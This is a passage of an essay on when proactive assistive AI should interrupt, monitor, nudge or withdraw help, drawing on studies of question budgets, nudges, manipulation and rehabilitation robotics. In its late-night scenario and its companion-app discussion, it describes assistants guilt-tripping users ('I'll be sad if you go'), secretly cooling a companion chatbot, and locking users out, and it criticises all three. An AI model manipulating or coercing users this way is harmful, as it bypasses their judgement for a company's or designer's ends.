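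The formula has the same gap because it assigns no penalty to an accepted offer, even if the person did not need it or would have learned something by managing alone. Someone worried about learned reliance could add a penalty for each accepted offer. In the example above, a penalty of 0.3 would raise the threshold at p_need 0.32 from 0.61 to 0.75, but nobody has yet measured what the penalty should be.

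### Rationing questions

An assistant that is already working on a request can also interrupt by asking questions. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes that it ask only if the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden on the user. Suppose an assistant is booking a therapy appointment and is 60% sure that the user prefers mornings. If the right slot is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing, booking a morning slot now is worth 6 points on average and asking first is worth 10. The assistant should therefore ask if the burden on the user is less than 4 points. If it were 95% sure, asking would add only 0.5 points.

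This rule depends on good estimates too, and a simple cap may work better. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, October 2026) gave AI agents an interruption budget, a hard limit on the number of optional questions per task. Eight models handled customer-service requests such as exchanging an order or changing a flight. Each question counted as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have done without it.

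| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Loss of task reward, in points out of 100 | Share kept of the reward that asking adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Agents with a question limit kept 86 to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions. But agents that asked nothing already earned most of that reward, so the last column is the fairer measure. Agents limited to one question lost half the benefit of asking. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a limit suits users who would give up more than about two points of reward to save one unit of attention.

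Gentler methods did little to reduce how much attention the agents demanded. Telling them to ask sparingly cut it by only 16%, and a version of the value-of-information rule did not cut it at all. Asking better questions helped more. On phone-support tasks without a limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points from them, while the much newer GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points.

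The attention cost depends partly on a language model's judgement, so Zhang and colleagues compared it with people's judgements. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. In 75% of the comparisons where they gave a clear answer, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring. Pointless questions seemed to cause the fatigue, since question length made almost no difference.

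All the users in these tasks were simulated, and the savings were much smaller in other tasks. When the agents did research for a user who held many of the clues, budgets reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16% and lowered the reward by three points. In a shopping task, even agents with no limit discovered less than a third of what the customer wanted, so they were asking too little or asking badly. A conversation about distress may be more like these cases than like changing a flight, because someone who has had a terrible day may want to be asked about it, and being asked is then part of the help.

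### Better timing needs more monitoring

A system that rarely interrupts people can still be very intrusive, because it usually monitors them to determine when to interrupt. The email software that Horvitz and his co-authors described estimates a person's focus from their calendar, the sound in their office, the program on their screen and their use of the mouse and keyboard. The states it tries to distinguish include "private time" and a personal focus on family.

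More data does improve timing. In *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded over 500 hours of computer use by volunteers, mostly students, with a screenshot every second. They then tested whether AI models could tell when the volunteers had turned to an AI assistant. The best model without special training was right 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Models did better when given a longer stretch of recent activity, and better still with a memory of the user's habits. Training on 741 real examples raised one small model's accuracy from 57% to 74%, while the same number of synthetic examples raised it only to 62%.

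Each of these improvements requires the system to observe or store more of someone's life. Tang and colleagues let participants delete any screenshot and filtered out banking and medical applications, and acknowledge that such recordings carry a risk of surveillance. A commercial assistant would need to monitor the user whenever it was on. The demonstration software released with ProactiveBench checks the user's activity every 15 seconds by default, even if it never interrupts.

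Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much a person minds being watched. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone gets ten messages a day, each worth 5 points if it arrives at once and nothing if it arrives later. They are in deep focus half the time, when an alert does 10 points of harm, and idle the other half, when it does 1. A system that cannot tell when they are idle should stay silent, because its alerts would do 5.5 points of harm on average, more than a message is worth. If it could tell perfectly, it would send alerts only for the five messages that arrive in idle time, gaining 4 points each, or 20 a day. A person who would give up more than 20 points a day to avoid being watched is therefore better off with the system that cannot tell and stays silent.

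Designers can reduce the amount of monitoring. The small model that Liu, Zhang and colleagues built runs on an ordinary laptop, so its constant checking doesn't have to send data to a company's servers. When it predicts that help is needed, though, it passes recent activity to a larger language model, which may run elsewhere. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained an assistant on simulated people instead of real users' logs, then adjusted it on the device using each person's feedback. The 34 participants in their study reported more trust and comfort as the assistant adapted to them, although they were responding to scenarios rather than using it in daily life.

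A simpler approach is to interrupt at moments that people mark themselves. Developers, for example, choose when to commit code, and their software already records each commit. Ending a meeting or closing a laptop might serve the same purpose for other people. These moments suit reminders and summaries. They are less useful for responding to distress, which rarely coincides with them. Detecting distress also requires the most sensitive data, including inferences about emotion that the law limits in some settings.

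### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

People who favor acting early can accept every formula in this section and still reach the opposite conclusion, because missing someone's distress can do more harm than many false alarms. In the stress example, the detector raised 95 false alarms to catch 45 real cases. That is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one case outweighs the harm of about two false alarms. The benefit may not be that large for mild stress, but it very probably is for a panic attack or the hour before a relapse into smoking.

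PRISM's threshold behaves the same way. If a miss is weighted 50 times as heavily as a false alarm, the threshold at p_need 0.32 falls from 0.61 to 0.06, and the system should speak almost every time it suspects a problem. Fu and colleagues see the danger of relying on such a calculation alone and want fixed rules to ensure that critical security warnings always get through. A wellbeing product could have a similar rule for signs of suicide risk.

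The formula may also undercount misses. It counts no loss when the system withholds help that a person would refuse, yet someone in a very bad state may refuse help they badly need. The advocates of early action seem right to me on this point, and a system built only to predict acceptance would learn to leave such people alone.

The best argument against accepting frequent false alarms is that they can lead people to stop using the system. Xuan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who received mistimed help lost trust and began to ignore it or switch it off, and Mehrotra and Musolesi report that badly timed notifications can lead people to uninstall an app. Suppose each false alarm carries a 0.5% chance that the user turns the system off for good. At 18 false alarms a day, almost half of all users would have turned it off within a week, and the system would miss any later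 crisis among them.

The effect of repeated interruptions is hard to estimate from short studies. In the five-day trial of the programming assistant, developers accepted its offers at a steady rate, but the number of active users fell from 18 to 8. Kuo and colleagues interpret the steady rate as a sign that repetition did not wear people down. It could also mean that the people who found the offers annoying had stopped using the tool, although some of those who left may have finished their required days.

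The right balance also differs between people. One developer in that trial wanted a review after every commit, and another found it annoying to keep dismissing the offers. No single pair of costs would suit them both, but in PRISM the system's developer sets these costs.

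## The case for leaving control with the user

Some people think developers should not be making those trade-offs at all. They believe a system may steer a person only in ways the person has chosen and can refuse, even when the steering is for that person's own good. This rules out much of what advocates of early action want, along with some steering that interrupts nobody. For example, an app that quietly moves its sleep exercise to the top of the menu at midnight doesn't demand attention, but its designers are still trying to change what the user does.

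### Nudges and hypernudges

The best-known opponents of this view are the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) describes a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director has to put the food in some order. She could pick the order that leaves customers best off, a random order, the order that makes them as fat as possible, or the order that gives them what they would have chosen anyway. The last option may be impossible, even though it sounds the most respectful, because if the order changes what customers take, they may have no earlier choice to match. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that some influence is unavoidable and that planners should use it to do good, provided people can easily opt out.

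Sunstein and Thaler cite evidence that people's preferences are often weak. When employers enrolled workers in a savings plan automatically but let them opt out, enrolment rose dramatically. Patients are far more likely to accept a risky procedure if told that 90% of people are alive five years later than if told that 10% are dead. In such settings, Sunstein and Thaler think it would be "fanatical" to let freedom of choice override every concern about welfare.

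A cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, and an assistive system likewise has to set defaults, such as whether late-night prompts are on or off when someone installs the app. A designer could make every user decide, but Sunstein and Thaler point out that forcing a choice on people who would rather not make one is also paternalistic. Defenders of user control can accept this about defaults, but the argument doesn't justify much else, because an assistant does not have to send a message at midnight, let alone work out which wording a particular user finds hardest to resist.

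Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, uses the term hypernudge for a nudge driven by data. A hypernudge adjusts a person's options in response to what that person does, sends data back to the company, and draws on patterns across the whole population of users. Google Maps, for example, tracks each driver and recalculates the route when the driver ignores a suggestion, whereas a speed hump treats every driver alike, including the driver of an ambulance. A single change to a hypernudge can affect millions of people at once.

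Suppose a wellbeing app tries several bedtime messages on a mother, detects that she puts the phone down only when the message mentions her children, and sends that one from then on. She can ignore it, but she no longer sees the messages the app discarded and doesn't know why she gets this one. Her right to opt out therefore protects her less than it protects a customer who can see all the options.

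Yeung doubts that consent forms solve the problem. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts online would take 244 hours a year, and companies often find uses for data that nobody foresaw when users agreed. She also argues that agreeing to share data is not the same as agreeing to be deceived.

### When influence becomes manipulation

The message about the children looks like manipulation, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define as hidden influence that its target is unaware of and could not easily discover. Persuasion and coercion, by contrast, happen in the open.

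Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that manipulation can also be open. He borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice plans a trip to New York and her father keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice may fully understand what he is doing, but she feels so guilty that she cancels.

Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target noticed it. Whether a salesman had manipulated a customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, and governments might teach the public to be warier instead of restraining the salesmen.

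In Klenk's own account, manipulators choose a method of getting someone to do something without caring whether it shows that person any reasons to do it. Janice's father may be right about New York, but the guilt would have worked just as well if he were wrong. Klenk adds that such manipulation is often permissible, as when parents deal with small children. An algorithm rewarded only for getting users to bed fits the definition, since its reward does not depend on giving them reasons.

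### Four tests and one late night

These arguments suggest four questions about any attempt to influence a user:

- **Disclosure:** Would it still work, and would the user still accept it, if they knew what the system was doing and why?
- **Refusal:** Can the user say no at little cost, without having to keep saying it?
- **Reasons:** Does it give the user something to weigh, or does it work around their judgement?
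- **Goal:** Is the aim the user's own, or someone else's?

Yeung applies a version of the disclosure test to the cafeteria by imagining a sign at the entrance, which tells customers that the healthier food is more prominent because many of them want to eat well and find it difficult. The sign may remove the objection that the nudge is underhand, but Yeung expects it to change how well the nudge works. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who wrote that these techniques "work best in the dark".

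Suppose a woman's partner left her yesterday. At 1:30 a.m. she is still messaging an assistant and sounds increasingly distressed. The assistant could suggest a break, lock the app, say it will be sad if she goes, or follow a rule she set last week.

| What the assistant does | Disclosure | Refusal | Reasons | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Offers a break | Passes | Easy | Engages them if it explains the offer | Probably hers |
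| (b) Locks the app | Passes | Impossible | Ignores them | Possibly hers, but the developer decided |
| (c) Says it will be sad if she goes | May still work when disclosed | Easy on paper | Bypasses them | The company's |
| (d) Follows the rule she set last week | Passes | Depends on the rule | She weighed them last week | Hers last week, disputed tonight |

Offering a break works well if the assistant does it only once. If it asks again every five minutes, refusing becomes tiresome and the offer turns into pressure. The wording also matters. "It's half past one and you said you have work tomorrow" gives the user a reason to take a break, whereas "You're too upset to think clearly" mostly tells them not to trust themselves.

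Locking the app hides nothing from her, so it isn't manipulation as Susser and his co-authors define it. It is coercive because it removes the option she wants. Sunstein and Thaler would not defend it, since their argument depends on people being free to opt out. The lock might also cut her off from the only conversation available at that hour.

The program's claim to be sad works like Janice's guilt trip. Many users know they are talking to software and would still feel bad about leaving, so the disclosure test alone may not catch it. The reasons test does, because the program's supposed sadness is irrelevant to whether the user should sleep. Companion apps do send such messages when users say goodbye, and longer conversations usually benefit the company.

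In a harder variation, the assistant says it will be sad if she *doesn't* go to bed. The goal is now plausibly hers, but the method is the same. In *Designing Social Actors*, Alberts (2024) argues that how a system treats a person matters even when its intentions are good, which implies that a good goal does not excuse a guilt trip. Her thesis opens with an imagined morning of app notifications. A fitness watch responds to a rest day with "That's not what champions do", and a language app tells its user, "You made Duo cry". Exercise and Spanish lessons are worthwhile, but the recipient ends up wondering how she has disappointed all her wellbeing apps.

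### The rule from last week

Suppose that last week the woman told the assistant to end their conversations at one o'clock on work nights, even if she objected, and now she is objecting. Ending the conversation would override a competent adult who is plainly saying what she wants, but continuing would break a promise she asked for because she expected to object.

Advance commitments, which bind people's future choices, have worked well when people can still back out. Sunstein and Thaler describe a savings plan, Save More Tomorrow, in which employees commit part of their future pay rises to savings and can leave at any time. Many joined, few left, and savings rates rose significantly. But the plan relies on people not getting around to leaving. The woman is asking to be released from her rule, and the rule would be pointless if she could be released immediately.

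In a later post quoted on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, Sunstein wrote that libertarian paternalists would not let a government forbid the "weaker" self from winning, and that people who want to eat a lot of ice cream have a right to. His remarks don't settle this case because the woman wrote the ban herself. Respect for her choices is a reason both to enforce it and to lift it.

When she wrote the rule last week, she was rested and could look back on a run of bad mornings after late nights. Tonight she knows that her partner has gone, which she did not foresee then. It would be dangerous to let the assistant decide which choice is truly hers, because a system that is allowed to dismiss a refusal as not truly the user's could override anything.

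A reasonable compromise is to make a one-time exception easier to get than a change to the rule. A user who has limited her night-time use could get another half hour after a ten-minute wait, but could change the limit itself only in the daytime. The wait gives a passing impulse time to fade, and she can still have the extra time if she wants it after ten minutes. She should choose the length of the wait when she sets the rule, and no setting should block access to emergency help.

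The assistant can also check whether she endorses the rule on reflection by asking her the next afternoon whether she was glad the conversation ended. Suppose the rule ends ten conversations over two months, and she is glad about eight of them. If the other two came straight after bad news, she may want to keep the rule but add an exception. This check is imperfect, because once she has slept and is sitting among colleagues, she may underrate what the conversation was worth to her at half past one. But it gives her the final say at a time when she isn't distressed and the rule isn't ending a conversation.

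### Experiments on who starts the help

The argument so far has been about what people are entitled to, but psychologists have also tested whether unrequested help makes people feel worse. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, asked 761 full-time workers in the US to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some imagined requesting help and others imagined receiving it unasked, from either ChatGPT or a colleague. Participants then rated how much the helper threatened their view of themselves, for example by making them question their competence.

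Unrequested help from ChatGPT scored 2.70 for threat, compared with 2.37 for requested help. The difference was statistically significant but explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings. It was much larger for the human colleague, whose help scored 2.83 when unrequested and 1.83 when requested. An AI's help can therefore still feel threatening when people have asked for it, and people seem to dislike unrequested help from colleagues at least as much as from software.

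A second experiment, by Harari and Amir with 571 workers, is relevant to assistants that offer users a break. Threat ratings were 2.47 when workers requested the AI's help, 2.93 when the AI offered help and waited for an answer, and 2.84 when it drafted the presentation without asking. Asking permission therefore did not make unrequested help less threatening. It still matters for the refusal test, because a person can decline an offer before the AI acts.

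Diebel, Goutier and colleagues (2024), in *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive*, found a larger effect with 92 people. Participants imagined writing code more slowly than usual. In one version they asked an AI assistant to take over, and in the other the assistant remarked on their slowness and offered to take over. On seven-point scales, average satisfaction with the assistant was 4.23 when they asked and 3.14 when it offered. Their sense of having lost competence was 4.21 when it offered, compared with 3.45 when they asked, and the difference was larger among people who said they knew a lot about AI.

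Feeling less competent explains only part of people's reaction to unrequested help. In an additional analysis by Diebel and colleagues, such help lowered people's intention to use the assistant by 1.64 points. The drop was still 1.41 points after they accounted for the loss of felt competence, so about six-sevenths of it had some other source. One possible source is what the assistant offered to do. In both versions of the scenario, it would finish the code and share it with the team without letting the programmer review it, and an unrequested offer to do that is alarming. Offering a breathing exercise is much less intrusive.

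Two other experiments support leaving control with the user. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants reported more confidence in their own abilities when a workplace AI was less proactive. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found that unrequested help threatened people's self-image more when the task mattered to their identity. Coping with one's feelings may be such a task, though none of these researchers tested this.

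*Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) predicted that unrequested suggestions would reduce writers' sense that the text was theirs, but found no such decline. One writer did feel that "my territory was invaded". The paper suggests that the others kept their sense of control because they had put no effort into asking for the suggestions and could reject them freely. If so, being able to refuse help easily may matter more to people than whether they asked for it. Another possible explanation is that requested and unrequested suggestions appeared in the same place, so writers often couldn't tell them apart.

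*Who Owns the Text?* (2026) recommends that writing tools offer help on request, but acknowledges that users then have to remember the help exists and may miss useful suggestions.

One compromise is to let users set a rule in advance for when the AI steps in. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people sliding-block puzzles that required clearing a path for a red car. A third had no help. A third could press a button to have an AI make as many moves as they specified. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, for example asking for five moves whenever they had done nothing for ten seconds. Each puzzle started with a $3 budget, which fell by one cent every second and five cents for every AI move, and participants kept a bonus based on what was left.

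The button and the timer led to similar progress and similar spending. People with no help got about as far and finished with more money than the timer group. Timer users rated the AI's helpfulness 5.0 out of 7 and button users rated it 4.1, but with 22 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. The difference became statistically significant only after Luo and colleagues adjusted for how much help people had used or how far they had got. The timer may have affected both, so the adjusted result is weak evidence that people prefer the timer.

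Still, handing over the initiative did no visible harm, and some timer users liked it. One described the help as "a gentle nudge rather than taking over completely". The design also resembles the compromise for the late-night rule, since participants could not change the timer's settings in the middle of a puzzle but could stop the AI at any time with one click. However, the experiment did not test a conflict between a rule the user set days earlier and what the user wants now, and a blocked toy car is much less upsetting than a breakup.

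### Adults who choose a chatbot's company

The principle that protects people from pushy software also protects choices that many observers dislike. Yeung explains that in liberal thought, a person's choices about their own life deserve respect simply because that person made them, "however foolish or unwise". For example, a widower of 60 might talk to a companion chatbot every evening. He knows that it is a program, has thought the matter over, and prefers its company to the bridge club his daughter recommends. On this view, neither his daughter nor the developer may steer him away from the chatbot for his own good.

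This constrains protective design as much as commercial design. A developer worried about the widower might make the chatbot a little cooler each week so that he starts spending time with people again. That fails the disclosure test, since he would be furious to learn of it. The developer could instead tell him about the concern, suggest the bridge club once, or offer a wellbeing mode that he can turn on. It could also decline to offer romantic companions at all, because his right to choose does not oblige anyone to build what he wants.

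Respecting a user's bond with an AI system does not mean accepting everything the company does to maintain it. Choosing to talk with the system doesn't mean he has agreed to guilt trips when he tries to leave, or to messages timed for when he is loneliest.

### Preferences that the system has shaped

Critics reply that the widower's preference for the chatbot proves little if the chatbot helped to create that preference. Sunstein and Thaler made a similar point about cafeterias, where people may not have preferences until someone arranges the food. Yeung describes scholars who go further, arguing that technology shapes how people understand themselves, so no one has a fully formed self, independent of technology, that can consent to its influence. After two years with a companion that is always patient and never busy, the widower may find ordinary friends tiresome. The company cannot then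 use his low opinion of friends to justify its product.

This objection is strong, but it can't mean that every shaped preference is worthless. Friends, parents and books shape people too, and the daughter's advice is also an attempt at influence. A preference's worth depends on how it was shaped, so the four tests can apply to its history as well as to a single message. The man's preference deserves respect if the chatbot won him over by being good company and he would not mind learning how it worked, but it would not count in the chatbot's favour if the chatbot had learned to disparage his friends whenever he mentioned them.

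Developers could gather some evidence free of the system's influence by asking people how much they want to use it when they sign up, and again after a voluntary break. Neither answer is decisive. Sunstein and Thaler note that people can be surprised by what they end up liking, so someone who changes their mind after signing up may have learned what they like. The system's influence also matters for the late-night rule. If the assistant suggested the one o'clock limit and ticked the box in advance, the woman's choice last week has less authority than if she had come up with the limit herself.

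This objection applies less to some kinds of help. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrast nudges with boosts, which build a person's skill at making decisions and let the person decide when to use it. An app that dims the screen at midnight nudges its user, while one that teaches her to notice when a conversation is going in circles gives her a boost. She can use that skill in other apps, with friends, or after deleting the assistant. A boost requires her cooperation because she has to take part to learn the skill. It also works more slowly than a nudge and may do little for someone who is already in tears late at night.

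## The case for help that withdraws as people improve

A boost has worked once a person can use the skill it teaches without further help. The fourth view applies that standard to assistive systems in general. It holds that good help leaves people better able to manage alone, so a system should do less as they improve.

Rehabilitation robotics has the most exact version of this idea. A robot that supports a patient's arm or leg can measure how much force it adds and how far the movement misses its target, so engineers can write a rule for withdrawing the force and test its effects.

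### Slacking

Patients tend to put in less effort when a robot reliably corrects their errors, which engineers call slacking. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) looks back on 35 years of work with such robots and defines it as an automatic, slow reduction in effort when movement errors are small. Because slacking is automatic, even a patient who means to work hard may do it.

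Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation*, studied eleven volunteers who had lived with the effects of a stroke for at least six months. Each wore a robotic frame on the weakened arm and followed a moving target on a screen, while the robot learned how much force they needed at each position. The volunteers slacked, reducing their own output and letting the robot do the work. After the researchers added a term that steadily lowered the robot's force when errors were small, participants contributed more of the movement. The reduction applied mainly around the hand's current position, so help could fade where the arm was strong and remain where it was weak.

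*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (2009) cites a study in which people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when they walked in a robot that held their legs to a fixed pattern than when therapists supported them by hand. The review also explains that guidance changes the task, so a patient may become good at moving with the robot but learn little about moving without it. Similarly, one participant in the survey experiment described earlier relaxed because the AI would help anyway, though that participant was aware of relaxing.

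### The assist-as-needed rule

Assist-as-needed control gives the least help that lets a person succeed. Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, derived a rule for it by asking how a robot could keep a walker's errors small while using as little force as possible. The robot should minimise this cost:

cost = ½ × (next error)² + ½ × λ × (next assistance)²

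The constant λ sets how heavily assistance counts against error. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero shows that the best assistance is proportional to the next error. The robot doesn't know that error yet, so it has to predict it from a model of how people adapt:

person's next effort = f_H × present effort + g_H × error

Here f_H is the person's forgetting factor, a number below 1. Effort shrinks a little with every step unless an error renews it. The gain, g_H, sets how strongly the person responds to an error. Emken and colleagues also treat the leg as a spring with stiffness K. When they put the predicted error into the robot's side of the problem, they get a rule of the same form, apart from a term that mainly sets the starting force:

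next assistance = f_R × present assistance + g_R × error

With a forgetting factor of 0.8, assistance falls to 33% of its starting level (0.8⁵) after five trials without error. With a factor of 1, it never falls, however well the person does.

The derivation also gives the robot's best forgetting factor:

f_R = f_H / (1 + λK²)

Since λ and K² are positive, f_R is always smaller than f_H, so the robot must reduce its help faster than the person reduces effort. Emken and colleagues found an average f_H of 0.76 in healthy walkers. With their values for stiffness and λ, f_R comes to 0.40, so a factor of 0.8 would withdraw help too slowly for the average walker.

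If a small error persists from step to step, each side's force settles at its gain times the error, divided by one minus its forgetting factor. That division multiplies the walker's response by 4.2, and the robot's by 1.7 if the robot's factor is 0.40 or by 10 if it is 0.90. If the gains are similar, the side that forgets more slowly ends up supplying most of the force.

Emken and colleagues tested the rule on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. To imitate an impairment, a robot attached to the left leg pushed it upward during each step with a force of up to about 6% of body weight. The robot could also help by cancelling some of that push. Without help, people stepped much too high at first and adapted over tens of steps. Help made their early errors far smaller.

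At first the help declined but never reached zero, partly because nobody steps to the same height every time and the robot treated that variation as error. The researchers then made the robot ignore differences within three standard deviations of each person's usual step, and the help faded to zero for all ten people. When the push stopped without warning, their steps showed that they had learned to counter it about as fully as they had without any help.

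Four of the ten also walked with the robot's factor set to 0.90. The robot ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push, and these walkers learned significantly less about countering it. Four people is a very small sample, but the result matches what the equations predict.

### Results with patients

Healthy people adapting to a push within minutes are very different from patients recovering over months, and clinical results are mixed. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis in which robot therapy brought small but significant gains over usual care. In other trials it cites, robots did about as well as a similar amount of training with a human.

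Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early version of the Lokomat, a robot for walking therapy, and did nothing active to prevent slacking. In the other, a robot moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive. Both results fit the theory, but there are only two, and Reinkensmeyer helped develop the theory.

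*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* reports an analysis by Casadio and Sanguineti in which patients who slacked more made smaller gains. Patients with worse injuries might both slack more and recover less, so the correlation doesn't prove that slacking reduced their gains. Slacking also doesn't always appear. In *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises*, two patients trained with a robot that would have increased its help if their movements had got worse, but its help did not increase over five trials.

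There is fairly good evidence that patients stay more active when a robot leaves them work to do. *Patient-cooperative control increases active participation of individuals with SCI* (Duschau-Wicke, Caprez and Riener, 2010) reports this effect in a single session with 11 people who had spinal cord injuries. It is much less certain that gradually reducing help produces a better recovery than steady help. The 2009 review called for randomised trials that compare control rules directly.

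Fitzsimons and colleagues did find lasting benefit from a different design, in which the robot blocks wrong movements but never makes the right ones for the person. In two studies with 68 people in total, this training improved skill more than unassisted practice, including in tests a week later. The robot interfered less with people who made fewer mistakes, rather than reducing its help on a schedule.

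Software can also learn when to withdraw help. *AR3n* (Pareek, Nisar and Kesavadas, 2023) trained a controller for handwriting practice on simulated patients. The controller's reward falls when the pen strays from the line and when the robot applies force, with a further penalty for abrupt changes. It therefore does best by helping only when this reduces the error enough to outweigh the penalty for force. In the phone study in India, by contrast, the algorithm was rewarded whenever students accepted a suggestion, so nothing in its reward favoured fewer suggestions as they improved.

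### Scaffolding and fading

Teachers call temporary support "scaffolding" and its gradual removal "fading". A maths tutor might work through one equation in full, leave the last line of the next to the student, then the last two lines of the one after, and go back a step if the student gets stuck. The tutor roughly follows the assist-as-needed rule, but without calculating how much help to give.

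Many talking therapies are also meant to end. In cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits, patients practise between sessions so they can eventually do without the therapist. Someone afraid of buses might take the first ride with the therapist, the next with the therapist on the phone, and later ones alone.

A chatbot could do much the same for someone who panics before meetings. It might lead them through a whole breathing exercise the first few times, later ask which steps they remember, and eventually suggest that they try it alone and say how it went.

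### Reflective questions and finished sentences

Before deciding how fast to withdraw help, a designer has to decide which part of the work the person should do. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, compared two answers in an experiment with 401 people. Participants spent at least 15 minutes writing about things they were grateful for, or writing a letter to someone they appreciated. Researchers assigned them at random to one of two kinds of AI help, both based on the language model GPT-4o:

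- **Scaffolding:** An open-ended question appeared beside the text after 20 seconds without typing, or when the writer asked for one. The AI never wrote any of the text.
- **Co-writing:** After a pause of about one second, the AI proposed the next words in faded type, and the writer could press a key to accept them. Writers could also request suggestions in a side panel.

The balance of positive over negative feelings improved by 0.8 to 1.6 points with co-writing, on a scale from −24 to 24, and did not improve with questions. Advocates of fading would probably expect the questions to do more good, because finding one's own words is part of the exercise. Life satisfaction rose by similar amounts with both kinds of help. Co-writers also found the system easier to use.

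On a slider dividing ownership of the text between writer and AI, people who received questions gave themselves more of the credit than co-writers did, although a separate ownership scale showed no difference. In written comments, 12% of those who received questions said the help made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of co-writers. Co-writers who accepted more of the AI's words felt less ownership and control, and their wellbeing did not improve more. Most co-writers accepted little, with average acceptance rates of 12% for letters and 18% for the other task.

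Questions didn't prevent reliance altogether. One person in the scaffolding group became less involved over time and wrote that "it just felt like I was completely relying on the ai".

The comparison may have been unfair to the questions, which came later than the co-writing suggestions and were easier to miss. Of the people meant to receive questions, 16% reported that the assistant was unavailable, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% of co-writers. There was also no group without AI, so the improvements may have come entirely from writing about gratitude. Most importantly for the fourth view, each person had only one session, neither kind of help faded, and nobody tested how well participants wrote or felt when they later did the exercise alone.

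In *Reflective Agency*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six journaling and reflection apps already on sale (Day One, Mindsera, Replika, Rosebud, Wysa and Youper) and recorded how much of the work each leaves to the user. Day One offers templates and otherwise lets people write. Mindsera prompts them in stages, then automatically summarises their state of mind, for example as 25% stress and 75% frustration. Kim and colleagues worry that a summary delivered straight after an entry may stop people from working out for themselves what it means.

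They also surveyed 20 users of such apps. Sixteen preferred to start reflecting always or mostly on their own initiative. Thirteen disagreed that an entry rephrased by AI would still reflect their own thoughts. Fifteen found it very helpful when AI expanded an entry with prompts or interpretations, and ten found summaries and tags very helpful. They conclude that too much automation can erode people's agency, but a list of features and a survey of preferences can't show that it has done so.

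The survey also complicates the case for fading. Respondents wanted more structured guidance when they were sad or anxious than when they were happy or inspired. A system that has reduced its help during a good month may therefore need to increase it again if the person has a bad evening.

### Where the analogy with movement fails

The treadmill robot measured the height of every step, over hundreds of steps in a session. Coping has no such measure, because help can hide how slowly a person recovers alone, as in the invented example of ten weekly episodes. Emken and colleagues could check what walkers had learned by changing the forces on random steps without warning. Testing coping the same way would mean withholding help at random from people in distress, which might do them real harm.

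Ordinary variation is also harder to handle. Suppose a person's unaided panic episodes last 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A system that responded to every long episode might never withdraw, as happened with the first version of the walking robot. But if it ignored every episode within three standard deviations of the average, it would treat 59 minutes of panic as normal.

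Fading also assumes that practice can build the missing ability, which is not true for everyone after a stroke. Reinkensmeyer reports that people with a poor sense of their fingers' position did not benefit from intensive robotic hand training, and that about half of all stroke survivors have some deficit of this kind. Withdrawing help from these patients would make them fail more often without improving their skill. Success also matters for motivation. One of Reinkensmeyer's earlier participants asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?"

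Some help should not be withdrawn at all. As a graduate student, Reinkensmeyer befriended a woman with severe cerebral palsy who needed help with cooking and eating. She asked for a robot that could turn the pages of a book, and gradually reducing that help would have made no sense. Someone with a chronic illness may need medication reminders for life and, like a person who wears glasses, may have no reason to want to manage without them.

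Company is another such need. The widower in the previous section talks to his chatbot every evening for company, so the system has no error to correct. If he wanted more human company, the chatbot could help him arrange it and take up less of his time as his friendships grew. If it withdrew before then, he might be left without the chatbot or friends.

### Withdrawal during distress

The most serious objection is that withdrawing help can be cruel, and sometimes dangerous. If the woman whose partner has just left her opens the assistant at 1:30 a.m. and it suggests that she try to manage by herself because she has used it often this month, she may take it as another rejection. If she is at risk of harming herself, the assistant may have turned her away when she most needed a response.

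Defenders of fading reply that help should fall only as a person shows recovery, never just because a set number of weeks has passed. The assist-as-needed rule already does this, because it restores help when the person makes errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that help starts at 100, the forgetting factor multiplies it by 0.8 after each episode, and each minute an episode runs over its target adds two points. Five episodes without an overrun reduce the help to 33. If the next one runs over by 20 minutes, the rule raises the help to 66, whereas a fixed schedule would cut it to 26.

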